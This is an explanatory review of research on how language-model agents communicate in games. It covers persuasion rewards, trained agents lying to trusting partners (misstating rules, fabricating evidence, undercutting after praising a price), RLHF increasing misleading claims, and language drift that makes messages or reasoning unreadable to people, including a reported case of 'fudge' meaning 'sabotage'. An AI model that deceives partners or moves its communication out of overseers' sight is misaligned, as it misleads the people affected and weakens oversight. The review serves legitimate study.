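Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate behavior to the reward for the game's result. Some forms of it leave the goal unchanged. Suppose a program gives each situation a score and adds every change in that score to the agent's reward. Over a whole game, these shaping rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. If every game begins with the same score and ends at zero, the total is the same whatever the agent does, so the shaping rewards can guide learning without changing which strategy is best.

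Sarkar's speaking reward is also a change in a score, the crewmates' total belief in the truth. An agent therefore can't gain by misleading the others and then correcting itself, because it loses in the first step what it regains in the second. But the final beliefs don't go back to zero, each reward goes only to the player who just spoke, and no one is penalized when beliefs fade between discussions. The reward therefore does change the agents' incentives, and it is substantial. If three living crewmates go from guessing among three suspects to being certain of the impostor, the total reward for their discussion is 2, which is also the difference between winning and losing the game.

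This reward gives speakers an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose there are three suspects, and accusing Green moves 0.6 of the crewmates' total belief to Green, half of it from each of the other two. The speaker gains 0.6 if Green is the impostor and loses 0.3 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore positive whenever the chance that Green is guilty is above one third, and a more forceful accusation increases it, so a speaker who is 40 per cent sure does best by sounding completely certain. Adding up the logarithms of the beliefs instead would remove this incentive, because the speaker's expected reward would be highest when the listeners were exactly as sure as the speaker.

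A false message also gets the same reward as a true one that persuades the other players equally well. Sarkar and colleagues report that crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever was most convincing. In one published discussion, a player has just found Purple's body in one room. Green then says there is a body in another room and that Red killed Blue, although Blue is alive and taking part in the discussion. Red really is the impostor, and the crewmates vote Red out. With small models it's hard to tell invention from bad memory, and they leave open whether larger models would do the same.

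Their reward is positive only when the listeners move towards the right answer, whereas the Minion in One Night Werewolf earns reward for turning other players against an innocent player, as the role requires. Zhang and colleagues warn that outside such games, rewarding influence alone could produce persuasive agents that pursue the wrong ends. They recommend checking whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a worthwhile goal.

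They also tried separate instructions for reading and influencing other players, without any training. Qwen3-4B won 21 per cent of its Werewolf games on the villagers' side with neither instruction, 12 per cent when told only to plan how to influence others, and 34 per cent with both instructions. This fits the idea that persuasion does harm when the agent suspects the wrong player, but the influence instruction alone helped the other four models, some only slightly.

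In a social dilemma, *GameTalk*'s influence signal rewards something close to a con. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, the agent's best reply is always to defect, so its influence rises from 1 against a partner that never cooperates to 5 against one that always does. The agent can earn this reward by promising to cooperate, and the size of the reward depends on what it could gain by betraying the partner's trust. The DPO agent that undercut its partner in *GameTalk*'s pricing game was trained with this reward, and its influence score rose from about 10,100 to 13,700. Undercutting was profitable even without the influence reward, but the reward gave the agent a further reason to persuade its partner to leave itself open to being undercut.

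## Do trained agents use messages to inform or to mislead?

Trained agents do both, depending largely on their partner. In Trust-and-Split, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own score kept telling the truth to a partner that would claim every coin regardless of the messages. The same kind of training produced false claims when the partner was a larger model that believed what it was told. Even untrained models benefit considerably from a message channel, so the channel can be exploited.

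### What is a message worth before training?

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this with Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In their four-player Stag Hunt, everyone earns 10 points if all four hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3. Hunting stag gives the higher expected score only if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the other three will all hunt stag. If the others decide independently, that takes about 67 per cent confidence in each of them.

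The four models never hunted stag when they played together without messages. When each could broadcast a single word before moving, they usually sent "stag", and the reported cooperation rate was 48.3 per cent.

The real effect may be twice as large. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, the reported cooperation rate with messages was 50 per cent, yet players averaged exactly 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if all four hunted stag every time. The program may have counted each message as an action, so that perfect cooperation came out as 50 per cent. In that case, a reported rate of 48.3 per cent would correspond to an actual rate of about 97 per cent.

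Stag Hunt is an easy case for cheap talk, because a player who says "stag" and expects the others to believe it does best by choosing stag. Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a harder game. Each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to put into a pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among them. A player therefore gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute. Players can then spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but the average payoff over ten rounds fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5.

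Punishment must explain the fall, since players who contribute nothing and punish nobody keep 200 tokens each. At the observed contribution rates, players would have averaged about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them if nobody had punished. So punishment destroyed about 73 tokens per player without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who announced cooperative intentions became targets. When the researchers raised the multiplier to 4, contributors got back every token they put in, and everyone in the games with messages contributed everything.

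The study compared messages with a curriculum, in which agents first played simpler games: a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player version and a short public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson, which the program added to the agents' prompts without changing any weights. The agents then played the ten-round game with punishment but no messages.

| Earlier games | Advice in the prompt | Average payoff |
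|---|---|---|
| None | None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game | Strategic lessons | 199.0 |
| All three, in random order | Strategic lessons | 182.0 |
| All three, from simple to complex | Strategic lessons | 153.6 |
| All three, from simple to complex | Neutral remarks | 251.1 |

The full curriculum cut payoffs by 27.4 per cent compared with no curriculum. The last row suggests that the lessons caused this, because the same games with neutral remarks such as "Consider your options carefully" in place of the lessons gave the best result. One lesson recommended defecting from the first round, which makes some sense in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma but is poor advice for ten rounds with punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou found this "learned pessimism" in 62 per cent of the reasoning they coded, compared with under 5 per cent with neutral remarks. But pessimism alone would have left the agents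 with 200 tokens, so they must have punished each other as well.

The curriculum taught through text and began with games that reward defection, and Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that a different sequence might have worked, so this isn't a general comparison between talking and training.

### Steadier play is not the same as honest play

In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) studied smaller models: Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Falcon 3 (7 billion), Granite 3.3 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing how many rounds to expect. In half of the conditions, each copy wrote a one-sentence message before every move. The prompts described the game in six ways, for example as a business or team matter, and each condition had 100 games.

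For each condition, Lore and Heydari calculated the share of players cooperating in each of the ten rounds, fitted a smooth curve to these shares and measured how far they typically lay from it. Messages reduced this error significantly in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and description. With the neutral description, Qwen's error fell from 0.374 to 0.058. Falcon and Gemma's cooperation was already fairly steady without messages, so their error fell less. In four combinations the error rose, though not significantly.

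The size of the errors suggests that messages may have broken a habit the players shared, though the paper describes the effect mainly as a reduction in random drift. If 200 players each tossed a coin, the share cooperating would typically vary by only about 0.035, so an error of 0.374 means that players in separate games were changing their moves at the same time. With the sampling temperature at zero and no messages, Qwen and Granite had an error of 0.52 in almost every description, which is about what you would get if everyone alternated between cooperating and defecting. Messages usually eliminated this error.

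In networks of 50 agents, where each agent sent one message to all its neighbors, limiting the message to one word sometimes made play less steady than when agents sent no messages.

The measure also doesn't show whether the agents used the channel well. A group that always defected would get a perfect score, and so would one whose members always promised to cooperate and then defected.

### How much can copies coordinate without talking?

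Some of the apparent effect of messages may come from the players being alike. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with thirteen models in single-round games without messages. Each model was told only that the other players were running the same model. On the scoring scale, −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome.

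In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, did much worse. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choosing at random would score 0.63 with the payoffs used earlier for that game, so these scores aren't good evidence of coordination.

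Copies of a model were much better at making the same choice than at making different ones. Several open models scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose different actions, because identical reasoning led both players to the same action. Team games with four to six agents were harder still. When each agent had three actions, most open models did worse than the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run the two strongest models on the team games because of cost.

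Trust-and-Split requires the two players to take different roles, which the copies were bad at. One should claim ten coins and the other none, but a player's own hand doesn't show which role to take. Communicating can therefore gain each player up to 22.5 points per round, the difference between mutual greed and full cooperation.

### Honest statements and greedy claims

The agents that Piche and colleagues trained with multi-agent GRPO reported their hands truthfully but still claimed all the coins, so they did not benefit from this channel.

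The agents' honesty is weak evidence that training encouraged truthfulness. If Bob claims ten coins whatever Alice says, the updates on average make her neither more nor less truthful. She probably kept reporting her hand because the model did so before training. Pairing her with a partner who would act on a lie would test her honesty better.

Piche and colleagues ran such a test, though with a different aim. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 agent against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The agent did poorly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit its partner, and its reward kept rising while the partner's fell. These results are averaged over three random seeds.

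Surprisingly, some of the agent's messages made false claims that its partner could have recognized without any hidden information. For example, the agent says that scissors beat rock when both players know that it has scissors and its partner has rock. It argues that the coins are therefore worth more to it and that the partner should claim less. GPT-OSS-120B, as the partner, accepted this. In the published example, it used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider whether the other player might be deceiving it.

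Compared with a round in which both claim ten coins, the lie earns the agent 5 more points and leaves its partner with 50 fewer. The agent's reward doesn't include its partner's loss.

A repetition against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, gave a similar result, with exploitation starting after about 150 steps. It used a single seed because of the commercial service's cost and limits, so it adds only a little support. Piche and colleagues say that the agent "sometimes" misstated which hand wins, but they don't give a frequency. Some of the agent's advantage could have come simply from claiming too much against a generous partner. Both partners are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and neither had much opportunity to reason.

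### Undercutting a price one has just praised

The DPO agent in *GameTalk*'s pricing game misled its partner more subtly. The paper includes a five-round game between two sellers of face cream, with the same 70-dollar unit cost as in the earlier example. The last column in this table follows from the game's demand formula.

| Round | The agent's message | Partner's price | Agent's price | Agent's profit |
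|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 is a safe bet, but it has doubts | $150 | $110 | $38,000 |
| 2 | 135 is fair, but perhaps not the best price | $135 | $123 | $46,905 |
| 3 | 135 is fair, but sellers must stay competitive | $140 | $117 | $43,005 |
| 4 | 145 is reasonable, but it needs to think | $145 | $124 | $47,520 |
| 5 | Asks what would happen if both charged 130 | $145 | $112 | $39,480 |

The agent charged less than its partner in every round, so it earned about $215,000 and its partner earned nothing. Each would have earned about $165,000 if both had always charged the most profitable joint price. The agent could have earned even more by undercutting less, since $144 would have been low enough to win the fourth round.

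The agent never promised to charge any of the prices it praised, but its partner's private reasoning shows that the partner took the remark about 135 dollars as acceptance. The partner then raised its own price. Because the partner was a fixed 3-billion-parameter Llama, the result is better evidence of what training can exploit in a weak opponent than of how well such talk would work on a careful one.

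### What counts as deception?

People usually call a statement a lie if the speaker knows it is false and intends to deceive. Knowledge and intent are both hard to establish in a language model, so researchers can instead look at what a message does. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of Among Us, treats deception as an action that changes what others believe and how they vote. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several measures, including the number of falsehoods and the mismatch between the listener's beliefs and the truth.

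In these games, a message can be called deceptive if the speaker has the correct information but the message makes the listener's belief about a fact or the speaker's next move less accurate, and if acting on that belief benefits the speaker at the listener's expense. A confused model could send one such message by accident, but accident is no longer a good explanation if these messages become more common as training rewards them.

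By this definition, the greedy agents in self-play weren't deceptive about their hands. The agent playing GPT-OSS-120B was deceptive when it misstated the rule and its partner gave in. The pricing agent was also deceptive, though a program that counted only false statements might have found none.

Broken declarations are harder to classify, because an agent may have lied or may have changed its mind after seeing what the others did. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what untrained agents said they would do next turn with what they did. It counted 44 per cent of declarations as dishonest when the rules didn't permit lying and 65 per cent when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. The 44 per cent may include changes of mind, so it may overstate how often the agents deceived anyone.

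It also matters whether the game requires lying. An impostor in Among Us has to hide its role, so a convincing false alibi is good play. In Trust-and-Split and the pricing game, no role requires lying and both players can do well by being honest, so deception there is better evidence of what a reward for winning produces by itself. Bidding for a contract is another such case. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents had deception rates above 84 per cent even when the prompt didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't improve its win rate. The paper also reports that deception increased as agents repeatedly revised their strategies.

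### When does lying stop paying?

With the losing hand in Trust-and-Split, an honest player earns nothing that round and a successful liar earns 10 points. A round of retaliation costs the liar at least 22.5. With later rewards discounted by 0.96, lying pays unless it raises the chance of retaliation by about

$$\frac{10}{0.96 \times 22.5} \approx 46$$

percentage points. About half that increase is enough to deter an open grab. A partner who wants honest messages therefore has to retaliate more reliably than one who only wants to discourage greedy claims.

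Such retaliation is possible because the game reveals the hands after each round, which exposes any lie about them. The agent that fooled GPT-OSS-120B instead lied about which hand wins, and revealing the hands exposes that lie only to a partner who knows or checks the rule.

Repetition alone doesn't remove the advantage of lying either. Lying was still advantageous in the ten-round games against GPT-OSS-120B. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often untrained models broke commitments over ten rounds of six games. Claude and GPT quickly became more honest in a public goods game, while Llama kept deceiving at a high rate in another game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player's sacrifice benefits everyone, GPT broke 10 per cent of its commitments in the first round and between 33 and 38 per cent in the fifth. The paper suggests that GPT learned to rely on others to volunteer.

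With a partner that does retaliate, an agent has a selfish reason to be truthful. The Advantage Alignment agents are the best example so far, since new agents trained against them learned to cooperate. Piche and colleagues don't report how often the messages in these games were true, but the payoffs show that the agents communicated useful information. If all ten coins go to someone and the player with the winning hand gets a share $f$ of them, the average payoff per player is $5 + 45f$. Two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6, even with the two failed runs included, so about 81 per cent of the coins went to the player with the winning hand. If players knew only their own hands, about half would.

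A skeptical listener can also make lying less rewarding. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents representing a company talked to a simulated customer. The customer's initial trust hardly affected how often the agents lied, but their lies succeeded more often when that trust was higher. An agent trained with reinforcement learning would therefore receive more reward for the same lie if its partner were trusting.

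Even well-meant messages can fail if they are too vague. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. At least one uninformed agent entered that room in 94 per cent of runs, and this rate fell only when the informed agent openly told the others about the danger. GPT-5.6 Luna often steered the others away without saying why, which was honest but didn't protect everyone.

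### Does reinforcement learning make agents less truthful?

The strongest evidence that training makes models more misleading comes from outside games. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. When the model did not know the truth, it made explicitly positive claims in 20.9 per cent of cases before this training and 84.5 per cent after. When the truth was negative, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. Training on human feedback resembles training against a trusting partner, because a pleasing answer can be rewarded before anyone finds out that it was wrong.

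Training in games doesn't always have this effect. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained agents in games where a majority tries to identify hidden players, and found that training changed how the hidden players deceived but not how much. On AI-LieDar, a separate test of truthfulness in dialogue, outright falsification fell from 62 to 47 per cent of dialogues. The share of majority players' speeches that cited specific evidence rose from 11 to 17 per cent in the games used for training and from 1 to 21 per cent in Spyfall.

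The hidden players made fewer false statements after training, but their win rate against Gemma-3-27B rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent. Their win rate against Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 37.5 per cent. The paper's interpretation is that the agents had learned to deceive their training opponent in particular.

The experiments with company agents also found that fine-tuning in the company's favor didn't significantly increase lying, while fine-tuning towards honesty reduced it. These were small supervised experiments with a few open models, so they could have missed a modest increase. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* used multi-turn reinforcement learning to reduce deception, so the method doesn't inherently push models towards lying, and its reward can favor either honesty or deception.

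Counting lies may still miss the more important change. When the company agents learned from dialogues graded for successful deception, their lies became more successful on a set of honest control dialogues, but there was no clear change in how often they lied when they had an incentive to.

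## Does the language stay readable to people?

The language often becomes hard for people to read unless something in the training keeps it readable. An agent that wrote good English at first can end up sending messages that only its partner understands. Researchers call this gradual departure from ordinary words or meanings "language drift". Methods from 2019 and 2020 greatly reduced it in small models, sometimes while improving task results. There is less evidence on current models, and much of it concerns private reasoning or languages that researchers asked models to invent.

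### Broken grammar, changed meanings and private conventions

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, 2020) studied drift in a game with two cartoon scenes. A speaker describes one scene, and a listener who sees both has to pick it out. Both earn 1 if the listener is right and −1 otherwise. The speaker was a small recurrent network that had usually learned to write captions before playing.

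The most visible damage is to grammar. A speaker trained on the reward without a KL penalty wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. People who read its messages picked the right scene from difficult pairs 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when they read captions from the model before reward training. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Words can also change their meaning while the grammar stays intact, which a check for fluent English would miss. Another speaker produced "the tent is in the tree," where "tree" apparently meant the ground.

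Conventions that only two partners share are the hardest to detect. In one game, the speaker said that Mike had a hat, which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the listener that had trained with this speaker chose correctly. The two agents may have learned to use the sentence only for a yellow hat, or for the darker picture.

Lazaridou and colleagues showed that such conventions can develop even in perfect English, with a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the scene. When training changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, its partner succeeded 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When training also changed how both agents processed pictures, the partner's success rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent.

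Agents can also start with no language and invent a code as they learn the game, which researchers call emergent communication. One such agent's partner interpreted its messages correctly 98 per cent of the time, but people did no better than chance.

### Why doesn't the payoff prevent drift?

Any wording that leads the partner to take the same action earns the same reward. Suppose Alice and Bob cooperate in Trust-and-Split, and both start saying "paper" for rock and "rock" for paper. An onlooker would think they were lying, but the coins would still go to the player with the winning hand, and each player would still average 50 points a round.

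They probably wouldn't make this swap in one step, because it loses points until both of them have made it. But small changes can build up when each player keeps adjusting to the other's latest habits. A KL penalty discourages unusual wording, but it hardly affects a convention like the one about Mike's hat, which uses only ordinary sentences.

Training with a fixed partner discourages such changes. Say Alice has rock, Bob has scissors, and Bob always leaves the coins to whoever he believes has the winning hand. If Alice calls her rock "paper", Bob thinks he has won and claims all ten coins. If she also claims ten, her payoff falls from 100 to 50, so training pushes her back towards the usual word. If Bob were learning as well, he might adapt to the new word instead.

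Lazaridou and colleagues trained four kinds of speaker both ways. The table shows how often people then picked the right scene on difficult pairs.

| How the speaker learned | Listener learned alongside | Fixed listener |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning mixed with captioning practice | 71% | 68% |
| Choosing among captions by a learned score | 81% | 86% |
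| Choosing among captions by predicting the listener | 86% | 87% |

Three of the four speakers did better with people after training with the fixed listener. If each figure is based on 400 judgments, as in the main comparison, even the gaps of 5 and 6 points are slightly less than two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Drift can still happen with a fixed listener. The speaker whose training mixed fine-tuning with captioning practice succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the fixed listener but only 68 per cent with people, so it had probably learned some of that listener's quirks.

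The same remedy worked in Among Us, where freezing one crewmate kept the others from settling on a convention of silence.

### From negotiation to translation

Lee, Cho and Kiela write in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) that agents can quickly diverge from human language when they train on a negotiation's result, even if they learned from human language first. Mike Lewis and colleagues encountered such drift in 2017 with negotiating agents, in the work that introduced Deal or No Deal.

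It's hard to measure drift in a negotiation because no turn has a single correct sentence. Lee and colleagues therefore used a translation game, in which the intended meaning is known. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. Both agents had learned to translate before the game and kept learning during it. The first agent had no incentive to stop writing, and its English messages became so long and repetitive that the researchers had to limit their length.

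They tried adding two constraints to the reward. The first is the log-probability of the English sentence under a separate language model, which rewards fluency but not accuracy. In the paper's example, an agent that means two elephants and a lion could satisfy it with "democracy is a political system". The second rewards English that another model can match to the photograph the French sentence describes.

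The scores below are in BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The English score measures how much the language has drifted, and the German score measures success at the task.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First agent fixed, second agent learning | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
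| Task reward and photographs | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| All three | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The task reward alone improved the German but cut the English score by more than half. Adding the language model made the English more readable, restoring most of its score, and improved the German further, perhaps because the second agent had originally learned to translate real English.

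The extra benefit of photographs is less certain. The English score rose by 2.0 points when photographs were added to the language model, but scores varied by 1.3 and 1.9 points across three runs of each method. More reassuringly, photographs also helped with the three other language models tested, by about 1.1 to 1.2 points.

In a game like Trust-and-Split, the program could apply the second constraint by checking whether "I have rock" matches the player's hand, but this would reward honesty as well as stable meanings. An agent could then no longer learn to bluff, which the designer may or may not want.

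### Relearning the language in every generation

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game but didn't need photographs or a separate language model. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher with its partner on the task reward for a limited number of updates.
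3. Have the teacher write messages for a range of situations, and train the student to imitate them, again for a limited number of updates.
4. Train the partner to understand the student's new messages. The student then becomes the starting point for the next round.

The student starts with fairly regular English and gets limited practice copying the teacher, so it can pick up consistent improvements but tends to miss the teacher's odd habits. In most rounds, the student's messages were more probable English than the teacher's.

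Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Lu and colleagues averaged these results over five random seeds.

A simpler alternative is to keep practicing on the original human data during training. With enough practice, this preserved English slightly better, by up to 1.2 points, but the German score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

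Seeded iterated learning has to continue for as long as the agent trains on the reward. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English deteriorated immediately while the task score kept rising. If the teacher trains for too long in each phase, its English drifts before the student starts copying it.

### Letting rewards choose the sentence or the move

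A designer can also freeze the language model so that the reward doesn't change it at all. In the scene game, Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model and had it write 20 candidate captions. A small reranker then chose one, and only the reranker learned from the reward. With a reranker that predicted the listener's choice, people found the right scene 86 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the captioning model alone and 69 per cent for fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

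Reranking keeps the grammar mostly intact, but the choice of sentence can still shift meanings, as it did with the reranking speaker that put the tent in a tree. The method also works only if the candidates include a useful message. If the frozen model writes a good negotiating message once in 100 attempts, a set of 20 will contain at least one about 18 per cent of the time.

Cicero, a 2022 system from Meta that plays Diplomacy, goes further by learning dialogue from human games and planning its moves separately. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues describe Cicero as a pretrained language model built into a larger system with game-specific modules. With this division, improving the planner doesn't directly push the messages away from human language. But it also means the part that writes messages can't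 learn from rewards which messages work best.

### Terse messages and invented words

The trained agents in *GameTalk* had a fixed partner, and their language changed in style more than in meaning. The reward for influencing the partner often led to terse, unnatural messages in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In one published game, the agent's entire message is "rock", used in its usual sense. The partner takes this for the agent's actual move and plays paper, and the agent wins with scissors.

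Conchello Vendrell and colleagues added a reward for messages that another language model judged to be natural. The agent's win rate then went from 56.1 to 56.9 per cent and its loss rate from 15.8 to 17.1 per cent. These differences are small enough to be noise, so the reward seems to have done little or no harm to the agent's play. The agent's bluff about rock now reads "You know Paper beats Rock, right, lets play Rock", which sounds more like ordinary chat but is still a trick. A judge of style also wouldn't detect a private convention between two agents that learned together.

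Larger models can invent words without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models ten pictures and had one model describe a picture for the other to find. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, Pixtral-12B and Llama 4 Maverick. When GPT-4o could use only one word, it invented words such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" for 14 to 64 per cent of pictures, depending on their type. When the limit was two or more words, it almost never did.

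The researchers also asked the models to invent a concise language, with a small dictionary for each set of pictures. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o pairs found the right flag 89 per cent of the time in this language and 79 per cent in ordinary English. The invented language also did better on everyday photographs, but not consistently on scenes of geometric shapes. When asked, the models could also make their messages hard for outsiders to interpret.

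Fifteen people tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's descriptions. They were right 85 per cent of the time with ordinary English and 43 per cent with the concise language, while GPT-4o scored 97 and 71 per cent without seeing the dictionary. But the ordinary descriptions had up to five words and the concise ones had only one. In a separate test with ordinary English, reducing the limit from five words to one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on flags from 94 to 78 per cent, so much of the drop may come from the shorter descriptions.

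People might also have done much better with the dictionary, which explains each invented word in plain English. Language that drifts during training comes with no such dictionary. Carmeli and colleagues only prompted their models, so the results show that models can use a new vocabulary when asked to, but leave open whether training on a payoff would produce one.

### Does better performance require less readable language?

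Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that it does, at least for models that reason before answering. In their analysis, a model reads a prompt $x$ and writes private reasoning followed by an answer. It earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If $P$ is the distribution of what people would write and $\pi$ is the model, language drift is

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

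This measure is large when the model almost never writes something that people do write. The KL penalty used in training takes the two distributions in the opposite order, so it is large when the model writes things that its reference model rarely would.

The first theorem is that rewarding only the answer permits unlimited drift. The proof constructs a model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original one never lowers the expected reward, but drift grows without limit. With supervised fine-tuning, drift is bounded as long as the model's fit to its training data never gets worse. The training examples include the reasoning, so a model that abandoned their language would fit them less well.

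By the third theorem, loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum possible reward. The proof uses the fact that a perfect model always gives the best answer, while people sometimes give others. A perfect model therefore gives zero probability to some things that people write, which makes its drift infinite.

This has less to do with readability than it seems. Suppose people answer a question correctly nine times out of ten, and a model uses exactly the reasoning that people use for each answer. If it's right 99 per cent of the time, its drift is only

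$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.99}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.01}\approx 0.14.$$

If the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the drift is about 0.37. If it is always right, the drift is infinite, even though a person might have written every sentence. With the distributions in the order that the KL penalty uses, the drift of a model that is always right would be only $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11. So the theorem depends heavily on how one measures drift.

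Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changed answers alone can produce the drift in their theorem, but they argue that on very hard tasks, people's usual reasoning leads to wrong answers. If a model kept that reasoning but gave right answers, its words would no longer have their usual meaning. That's a fair point, but a model could also learn to write the correct reasoning that people produce only rarely, which would still be readable. They also note that the theorem doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit.

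The theorems apply even less directly to messages between players. Private reasoning can turn into gibberish without lowering the reward as long as the final answer is right, but a message has to get a useful response from the partner. Gibberish will usually lose points if the partner is fixed and understands only English. The first theorem applies better when the partner is also learning, because the pair can change their language together and keep the same payoff.

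Experiments have given mixed results on whether keeping a model's language readable hurts its performance. In Lee and colleagues' work, constraints on the English improved the German translations. This doesn't contradict the third theorem, which is about the best possible model, not the one that training finds. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that penalizing a mixture of English and Chinese made a model's reasoning more readable but hurt its performance. They haven't yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

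Their own experiments compare a variant of GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with each method. To measure readability, they showed three other small models the beginning of a solution, without the question, and asked them to guess the trained model's answer. In the last two columns, a negative number means the solutions from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

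| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised | Readability difference, best versions | Readability difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve about 61 per cent of the problems but often kept writing after its answer, so it mainly had to learn when to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more about solving the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behavior. This fits the results, but Qwen is the only model that mainly had to learn when to stop, and it may differ from Llama and Gemma in other ways.

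Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement-learning runs were worse at predicting answers from each other's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs. This suggests that the models' reasoning drifted differently in each reinforcement-learning run.

The readability test is also indirect, because a reader can fail it when a solution contains a mistake, such as "2 − 25 = 23", or reaches the decisive step late. The published solutions are stilted but recognizably English. In one, a model labels a 100-dollar grooming fee as the total cost of the dog.

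### Can agents certify what their words mean?

More capable models can also give familiar words new meanings. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its private reasoning. The paper proposes testing the meaning of each word before agents rely on it.

Two agents see the same series of events and say whether a word applies, doesn't apply, or neither. A public record stores their answers. If both give a definite answer on $k$ events and contradict each other on $c$ of them, the contradiction rate is $\hat p=c/k$. The procedure then calculates an upper limit on the true rate:

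$$u=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2k}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}+\dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{k}},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. The word passes if $u$ is below a chosen threshold and the agents gave definite answers often enough. For important decisions, they then use only words that have passed.

With a threshold of 5 per cent, a word needs 52 comparisons with no contradictions, or 87 with one contradiction. The guarantee is approximate. A word with a true contradiction rate of 5 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of having no contradictions in 52 comparisons, instead of the guaranteed 5 per cent.

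Schoenegger and colleagues simulated agents with six color words and some random errors.

| Difference in meanings | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words | Words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

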